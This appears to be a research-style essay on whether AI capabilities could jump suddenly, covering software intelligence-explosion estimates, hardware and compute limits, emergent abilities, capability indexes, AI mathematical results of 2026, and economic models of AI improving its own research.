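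Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives the working in more detail. It considers an AI system able to do AI research and assumes that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, which is 4 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime. To allow for uncertainty, it widens this gap to between 2 and 6. It then lists ways to improve on human learning:

| Improvement | Factor |
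|---|---|
| Much more experience for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Faster communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low factors multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14, a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of this range to 10 because some of the factors may count the same gain twice. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude brings the total to 6 to 16.

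Nearly every step is a guess. The thirty years is reasonable, but estimates of the brain's speed differ by orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which would raise a lifetime of learning to at least 10^29 FLOP and remove the gap between people and AI. Landauer's limit offers a partial check. A brain running on 10 watts can erase at most about 3 × 10^21 bits a second, so at ten bits per operation it could not exceed 3 × 10^20 operations a second. Their upper figure would break that limit, and their lower one would require a remarkably efficient brain. Forethought's 10^15 is easier to believe, though 10^17 would pass this check too.

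The training figures for future AI are also assumptions. The largest runs of 2026 probably used little more than 10^27 FLOP. If a system trained on that amount could do everything a person can, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 4 or 5. The assumption that an operation on a chip is equivalent to one in a brain is made for convenience, and Forethought calls this part a toy calculation.

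The factor for more experience rests on an uncertain calculation. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but sees only 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years if it takes in one piece a second, which is far below Chinchilla's twenty tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla formula implies that a smaller brain that studied for much longer could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computation. Animals can't do this because they don't live long enough. But researchers fitted the formula to language models, and brains may follow a quite different one. The other factors have even less support, and Forethought admits that several are hard to know.

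Past progress offers little support for the high end. The largest gain Forethought cites is a hundredfold reduction, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Forethought also expects most of the room for improvement to be in getting better performance from the same compute. Nobody could cut the compute used to train an AGI by 13 orders of magnitude, because too little would be left for it to learn anything.

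Cannell expects much less room for improvement in software. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution reached similar designs in several separate lines of animals, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them. He compares AI with video games, where programmers soon got nearly everything they could out of each new console, and no one will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari. The comparison makes it plausible that fixed hardware limits what software can achieve, but it doesn't show where that limit is for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency is still growing about threefold a year, which would be surprising if researchers had almost reached the limit.

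### Ceilings and speed limits

A physical ceiling limits how far AI can improve, but it doesn't determine how long the improvement takes. Thirteen orders of magnitude would take thirteen years at an ordinary pace of tenfold a year, but would be an unprecedented jump if somebody found them all in a week.

A low enough ceiling on software improvement would still rule out the largest jumps. If software has only 6 orders of magnitude left to improve, the low end of Forethought's range, then better software alone can't produce more than six years of progress at once, which is less than the ten years AI Impacts looks for. With 13 orders of magnitude left, a ten-year jump would be possible, but it would use up most of the remaining improvement.

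Hardware could still become much more efficient, but only slowly, even ignoring the lead times for chips and power stations. Chips would have to double in efficiency about 22 times to get from Rubin to Landauer's limit, which would take about 45 years at one doubling every two years.

Chip production could speed up if robots built the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that once AI and robots could do all physical work, the number of robots might at first double in about a year. It bases this partly on American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. Factories that ran day and night under better management might produce twice as much. The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make, perhaps to weeks or even days. Doubling in days is physically possible even for something with a brain,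 since fruit flies can do it.

Using up the 5 orders of magnitude on Earth takes about 18 doublings. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, they would take

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 6 years

This would transform the world faster than any industrial revolution, yet it would be continuous throughout.

Software has no such delay, because a company can copy a better program to all its chips at once. But many improvements to AI only take effect after a new training run, and Cannell used this to calculate a limit on how fast an AI could improve itself. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million of the best AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level system took 10^26 operations, an AI that controlled every chip could retrain itself at most once a day. He thought an AI could rent perhaps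 a tenth of the chips, and concluded that a takeoff within days was possible but unlikely.

This limit has become much weaker. From 2023 through 2025, companies bought chips equivalent to 22 million H100s. If all of them worked together at full speed, they could do Cannell's day of training in a little over an hour. A tenth of them would take about half a day. Retraining therefore delays a jump less every time companies buy more chips. Finding an improvement worth training could take far longer, and no law of physics sets a minimum time for that.

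## Whether AI capabilities have jumped so far

Physics sets no minimum time for finding a better method, so the best guide to how suddenly AI might improve is how it has improved so far. That record includes both steady progress and abrupt changes. Epoch AI's general measure of capability rose in nearly a straight line up to the summer of 2026. That same summer, AI systems began to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

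### How steady improvement produces abrupt results

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p^100.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
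| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

From the top row to the bottom, the success rate on single steps rises by about five percentage points, but a customer who needed the whole task done would see a useless product become a dependable one. The task length in the last column is a steadier measure, because it grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate.

The steps in a real task are not independent. A system that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, so checking alone can raise success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that language models erred more often when the preceding text contained their own errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

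### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was three-digit addition, where small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right and the largest got about 80%. People who expected a sudden jump in AI capability took such cases as a warning.

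Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability came mostly from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all-or-nothing.

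Their explanation holds for most of those cases, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a proof with one false step is invalid and a program that almost runs is useless. Gradual improvement on a finer measure gives warning only if someone has found that measure and is tracking it.

Work from 2025 suggests that it is hard to predict which skills a larger model will have. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models that differed only in their random starting values. At some sizes, a few copies learned a skill well and the rest hardly learned it at all. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough even though the odds of learning the skill had risen gradually. Companies train very few models at the largest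 sizes. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to predict large models' scores on particular tasks from those of small ones. A simple scaling law fitted well in only 39% of cases. Developers can predict the next model's average error quite accurately and still not know which new things it will be able to do.

### Whether the transformer was a jump

The transformer is the AI method most likely to have caused a jump in capabilities. Before 2017, most language models used the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier word.

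Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, while the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold.

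Much of the missing gain appeared when researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Suppose that an LSTM's reducible error falls as C^(−0.08) and a transformer's as C^(−0.10), where C is compute. If the transformer gets ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.10/0.08), or about 18 times as much, to reduce its error by the same factor. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 1.8.

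By their estimate, the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. At those of 2023, the gains break down as follows:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| The other improvements | 2.6 |

The total is about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of it, and the first two changes together account for 88%. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress in these years as "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". Their finding is nearly the opposite of the view of Genewein and colleagues, who attribute most algorithmic progress to many small changes.

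Whether this makes the transformer a discontinuity depends on which rate of progress it is compared with. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, a 77-fold gain equals a little under two years of progress. Algorithms alone improved much more slowly. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested came to less than tenfold over eleven years, or at most 23% a year, and at that pace a 77-fold gain would take about 21 years. Adding another tenfold for improvements they took from other people's work, such as better data, brings this down to about ten years. The transformer therefore reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold when compared with other progress in algorithms, but falls well short of it when compared with growth in effective compute.

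The gain also came gradually. The transformer was less than ten times better at the smallest scales, and the rest of the gain came only as companies spent more on training.

These figures involve a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Also, few people have worked on optimizing large LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their analysis stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

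If they are right, a good method can go unnoticed in small tests, which supports Byrnes's view that researchers may have missed one. But this also counts against a leap by a small group, because a group with little compute would get little of the benefit and might never notice it.

### The trend in general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale by combining their scores on many tests. The underlying model of a test is an S-shaped curve:

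expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). On a test with s = 0.2, a model scores 12% if its capability is ten points below the test's difficulty and 88% if it is ten points above. At 14 points a year, models would go from 12% to 88% in about 17 months, without any break in the underlying trend.

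Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Other models had been improving by 6 points a year.

The arrival of those models is the clearest step in the data. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, which was 6.6 points above the best earlier model. Allowing for the three months between the two models, this put o1-mini about ten months ahead of a trend of 6 points a year. But the record had risen by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and o1-mini was two years ahead of that slower trend. Both figures are approximate because the scores are uncertain by several points.

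GPT-4 may have been a jump of similar size. It scored 126, about 13 points more than the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, or about two years of progress at 6 points a year. It also took nearly seventy times as much training compute as GPT-3. No other company's model beat its score until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run at the top of the index. If a big release uses up progress that would otherwise have come in smaller steps, we would expect a long stall after it.

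Nothing comparable has happened since. From 2025 to August 2026, the largest single increase in the best score was 3.2 points, by GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is less than three months of progress at the new rate, and it came seven weeks after the previous record. In mid-August the best score was 162.5, slightly below the trend line.

The rate of progress did change noticeably. Epoch AI estimates that the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. This is continuous but fast progress, much like the sharp changes in rate that AI Impacts found alongside jumps in older technologies. It is uncertain whether reasoning models caused the acceleration, because the estimated break in the index came five months before the first one. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are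 hard to verify. Developers choose what to train on partly with popular tests in mind, so two measures built from programming and mathematics tests could speed up together without a similar gain elsewhere.

A straight line on this index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks because, as with IQ, the step from 150 to 160 may not be as large as the one from 140 to 150. The index shows clearly when one model is far above the others, but it can't show whether underlying progress is constant or accelerating.

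### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure close to the last column of the 100-step table. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Since 2024 it has grown closer to tenfold a year.

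At the end of 2025 the leading measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The older trend would raise that to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the newer one to about 50. Both extrapolations are smooth, yet they differ by a factor of three after one year.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the trend was not an accident of the first set of tasks. But METR reported in February that the models had nearly exhausted the larger set too. A test that runs out of long tasks can't distinguish a model slightly better than the last from a vastly better one. METR also doesn't test every release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a jump in time horizon could go unrecorded for a while.

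### A jump for Google but not for the field

Whether a new model looks like a jump depends on which earlier models it is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on a different index, which Artificial Analysis compiles itself. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line, seven months older, had scored 30. Among Google's larger models, that was a 23-point jump. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 41, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also scored 53. Google had caught up with the leaders, which isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

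Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate, with Argon scoring above that trend. The company attributed the excess to more compute and more organisational investment. If that is right, Argon was a jump relative to time but not relative to inputs, so it doesn't contradict the assumption behind DeepMind's safety plan.

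*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a month later the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the recent gains. More compute and more help from AI could both have contributed. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, because they see the scores but not the inputs. Google may not have been typical, since METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up, according to the website Globaia.

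### The mathematical results of 2026

Progress in mathematics looks more abrupt than anything in these indexes. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered that level a good baseline for the hardest mathematics AI could do, and he also discussed a few open problems that AI had helped to resolve.

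That baseline was out of date by the summer. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, one researcher announced on July 23 that a 30-year-old conjecture was false, and another announced the same about a 153-year-old conjecture a week later. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, which an unreleased model had found using about $2,000 of computation in total.

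On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and that an average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of them, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

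The most striking of these concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem that goes unsolved for generations. The zeros of a certain function govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on one line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width beside that line. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the whole hypothesis.

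The most famous open problem in mathematics was solved in at least two large steps, by different companies. Christiano's argument implies that a weaker result will come before a stronger one. In this case, the weaker result gave about six weeks' warning of the stronger one.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how unusual the whole episode was. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 had fallen in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

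By AI Impacts' method, this count is a discontinuity of over 33 years, because 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years at the average rate before 2026. Even at the record rate of four a year, they would have taken eight years, which makes the discontinuity seven and a half years. The six months included many separate results, so this was a burst and not a single step. But no capability index shows a departure from trend nearly as large.

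### Capability, effort or a threshold

More effort explains part of the burst. The number of problems solved depends on how many are tried, and nobody had previously set a machine to work on 4,000. Leech and colleagues put the cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Human effort can raise such counts too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that after Thomas Bloom created a website collecting the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because readers found that a solution already existed.

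But effort can't explain most of it. If Litt's description of earlier models was even roughly right, they would have failed at these problems however many times anyone ran them. The method was also simple. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that nearly all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. The bound on the zeros was an exception to the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

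Fast searching for counterexamples, which are often easier to find than proofs, doesn't explain most of OpenAI's 372 results, since only 78 of them (21%) are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples made up about a fifth of what AI resolved and a quarter of what people had resolved over the previous decade.

The best explanation is that AI passed a threshold, as aeroplanes did in 1919 when they could first cross the Atlantic nonstop. AI's mathematical ability had been rising for years, from sums to school problems to olympiad problems. This didn't shorten the list of famous open problems, because the best mathematicians had already failed to solve every problem on it. Once AI could do things those mathematicians hadn't managed, the list began to shrink at AI's pace instead of theirs.

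The 100-step example shows how sharp such a threshold can be. OpenAI posed 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of about 9.3%. If, unrealistically, all the problems were equally hard and each needed the same long chain of independent steps, a model with twice the error rate per step would succeed with probability 0.093², or 0.9%, and would have produced about 35 results. A model with half the error rate would succeed 30% of the time and produce about 1,200. If error rates halve as quickly as METR's horizon doubles, each halving takes between four and seven months.

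Real problems differ greatly in difficulty, which makes the true curve less steep, and some may need an idea that greater reliability alone wouldn't produce. The calculation still shows that a model's output of theorems can grow tenfold in half a year without a sudden jump in its underlying ability, but it doesn't rule out such a jump. Companies keep their strongest models private, and Epoch AI's index covers models that outsiders can test, so a jump in an internal model could have gone unmeasured.

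The event is just as important if it results from crossing a threshold. The atomic bomb's jump in explosive power in 1945 also came from crossing a threshold, and its consequences for people were no smaller because the underlying physics was continuous.

### Whether anyone forecast it

Most mathematicians did not expect the solutions released in October. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after the release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the bound on the zeros was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

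People who followed AI closely made somewhat better short-term predictions. In August, a commenter in the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, and noted that AI had solved 3 of 50 open problems in a collection that Epoch AI maintains. Two months later, about 6% of the 4,000 problems had been fully solved. These are different sets of problems, but someone who applied the August figure to thousands of problems could have expected a few hundred results. They could not have used the success rate to predict which problems would be solved.

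In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI won gold five months before that deadline. Neither expected it, but the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest reason to trust his side of their disagreement more. It isn't specific evidence for a jump to AGI, because someone who expected fast but smooth progress could also have given the higher probability.

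Extending Epoch AI's trend line from 2025 would have given a nearly correct forecast of general capability scores in the summer of 2026. People were surprised instead by the theorems that AI systems proved, which nobody had a reliable way to predict from a score of 162.

### Which measure each side would accept

People who think AI progress is continuous can cite the indexes or the way prediction error changes as compute grows. DeepMind would divide progress by the inputs that produced it. By any of these measures, the largest steps since 2023 have been equal to up to about two years of progress, and the wave of mathematical results barely shows up. Christiano prefers an economic measure, which shows even less of that wave. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he expects that people who understood the new ideas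 would find some (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Yudkowsky's side has good reason to reject these measures, because an average over many tests can hide the one ability that matters. On this view, progress should be judged by when a system first does something that no person or machine could do before. By that standard, there were several abrupt changes in 2026, and the smooth index did not help predict them.

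The same series of models can appear to improve rapidly or not at all, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size.

Byrnes would not accept either side's evidence as a test of his claim, because it all comes from systems built around language models, and his claim is about the ability to keep learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test of roughly this ability, in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly and try to improve, and the models did poorly. If a model suddenly mastered such games with as much practice as a person needs, that would be much better evidence for an undiscovered method than proving many more theorems would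 be.

Some outcomes would be hard for anyone to dispute. At the present rate, the top score on Epoch AI's index rises 42 points in three years. If a model beat the previous best by that much within weeks, without a comparable increase in compute, that would be a jump by the standard of those who believe in sudden jumps. But if the first system to match people at most cognitive work scores only a few points above its predecessor, and the predecessor could already do nearly all of that work, AGI will have come gradually, even if that year brought many surprises.

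## Whether AI doing AI research could produce a jump

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but argue that an explosion need not follow, because good ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something else it needs.

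Yudkowsky sharpened the argument in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. People have improved their tools for centuries with much the same brains, but an AI that improves itself also becomes a better researcher. Yudkowsky claimed that progress should then either soon die away, if each gain leads to a smaller one, or run out of control, if each leads to a larger one. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that.

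### When the loop speeds up

Economists describe the loop with a short formula:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the level of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power. R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding research helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

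Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

This example assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling of S takes six months, which is slightly faster than the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for algorithms.

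| Doubling | Time it takes if λ = 1.2 | Time it takes if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| 20th | 0.4 months | 84 months |

With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take about 46 months in total, or 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

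In this model Yudkowsky is right about the long run, but both outcomes take a while to show. The first five doublings take 23 months in the exploding loop and 40 in the fizzling one. Someone watching the fizzling loop would see software become 32 times as efficient in a little over three years and might well call that an explosion. The exploding loop accelerates without any sudden step. It takes 35 months to improve software a thousandfold, less than nine months to do it again, and about two months to do it a third time.

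Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A ratio of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The loop would still speed up, but gradually, with each doubling taking 93% as long as the last.

### A minimum time for each training run

Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, since even Forethought's generous estimate of the remaining room for improvement is finite. The need for new training runs, which Cannell used to estimate a speed limit, limits progress much sooner.

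Suppose that every run takes at least a month and delivers one doubling. In the example with λ = 1.2, nothing changes for the first 13 doublings, which take about 39 months. After that, software doubles once a month, improving by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, each year, instead of becoming infinitely good at 46 months. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, that is about 3.6 years of normal progress every year.

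However, this limits how often a developer can train, not how much it can gain from each run. While one model is training, AI researchers could collect several doublings' worth of ideas and use them all in the next. Progress would come in steps, one per model. AI Impacts looks for steps equal to ten years of progress, which would need about 33 doublings in a single run.

### Whether ideas become too hard to find

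The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence. He cites a well-known 1960 model that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, based on the accelerating growth of world population.

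He also compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones left are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies increased research enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

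Diminishing returns of this kind are real, but they don't settle whether the loop fizzles. That depends on β compared with λ, and Thorstad's example of chips points the other way. Forty-three years of doubling every two years is a factor of about 3 million. For growth to stay steady, R^λ had to rise as fast as S^β, so

λ/β = log(3,000,000) / log(18) ≈ 5

People did the research for better chips and had to build ever more expensive factories. If each generation of chips had instead done the research for the next, in proportion to its performance, an eighteen-fold increase in research would have come very easily and progress would have exploded.

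The ratio is much less certain for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past algorithmic progress find no self-sustaining acceleration from knowledge building on knowledge alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the evidence on whether such acceleration appears once AI also supplies the labour as imperfect and mixed. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair for forecasts of growth through many orders of magnitude, but it is less of an obstacle to a forecast that the loop will speed up for only a few doublings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that λ and β need not stay constant, so a loop could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

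### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for neural networks, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet's first objection is that no intelligence is general. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He argued that human intelligence is specialised too, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

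Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns. Suppose that every sequence of coin flips is equally likely. Then someone who has seen a thousand heads in a row still has no reason to expect another. In the world people live in, a simple rule does much better. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so four heads and no tails give 5/6. This rule works for any biased coin. A person is more general still, because a person also notices when heads and tails alternate. Human intelligence is general enough that people can walk on the Moon, and Yudkowsky expected that people with a control panel could learn to steer an octopus-like robot. This reply is convincing. AGI has to handle the problems that actually arise, and the theorem says nothing about those.

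Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He said that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities, so a brain in a jar could not simply make itself cleverer. Yudkowsky answered that children had other people around throughout human evolution, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could manage without them, but an engineer might build such a mind. He pointed to Go, where AlphaGo began with a large collection of human games and AlphaGo Zero, less than two years later, needed none.

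Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. In AI research, a new training method has to be tested on real chips, which may take days. So a narrower version of Chollet's point still holds: however clever AI researchers were, they would still depend on experiments.

Chollet also observed that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress, in his view, has been roughly linear. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that β is large. But the number of scientists never rose in proportion to their discoveries, as the number of AIs doing research could.

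### The compute bottleneck

Laboratories have a fixed number of chips for experiments at any moment. If a million AI researchers arrived overnight, most of them would have to wait for a turn. Economists represent this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs gives. One example is

research output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

where K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, and both equal 1 today. Output is then also 1. With ten times the labour it rises to 1.82. With unlimited labour, 1/L vanishes and output reaches 2, so an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace.

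The result depends on how easily labour can take the place of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above has σ = 0.5. Other values, with the same equal weight on both inputs, give very different results for the same chips:

| Increase in research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
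| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If σ is below 1, the loop produces one burst of progress and then slows down, because extra researchers stop helping while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that, with fixed compute, the loop could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they think is fairly implausible.

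They tried to estimate σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute can probably substitute for researchers easily. This method puts σ at about 2.6, which is high enough for an explosion to be possible.

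But researchers may need experiments near the scale of the largest models, and those models kept growing. A company whose research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can run no more such experiments than before. The cost of each one has risen faster than researchers' pay. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

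The two estimates conflict because each is based on a different idea of which input is scarce, and the data are too thin to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is nearly the same as assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

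How much computing power limits AI research probably depends on how much a small experiment reveals about a large model. If a test at a thousandth of the scale were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. But small tests can mislead, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. AI researchers could ease this limit by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

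Writers in 2026 have mostly assumed a middle value of σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This has σ = 1, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental compute and models only how AI replaces human research labour. In that model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters a great deal because research tasks depend on one another, so the ones left to people delay the rest.

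### Other frictions

Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more scaling, new methods, and large groups of cooperating AI systems. They accept that growth from such a loop could in theory approach infinity in a finite time. But in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that, and it follows an S-shaped curve.

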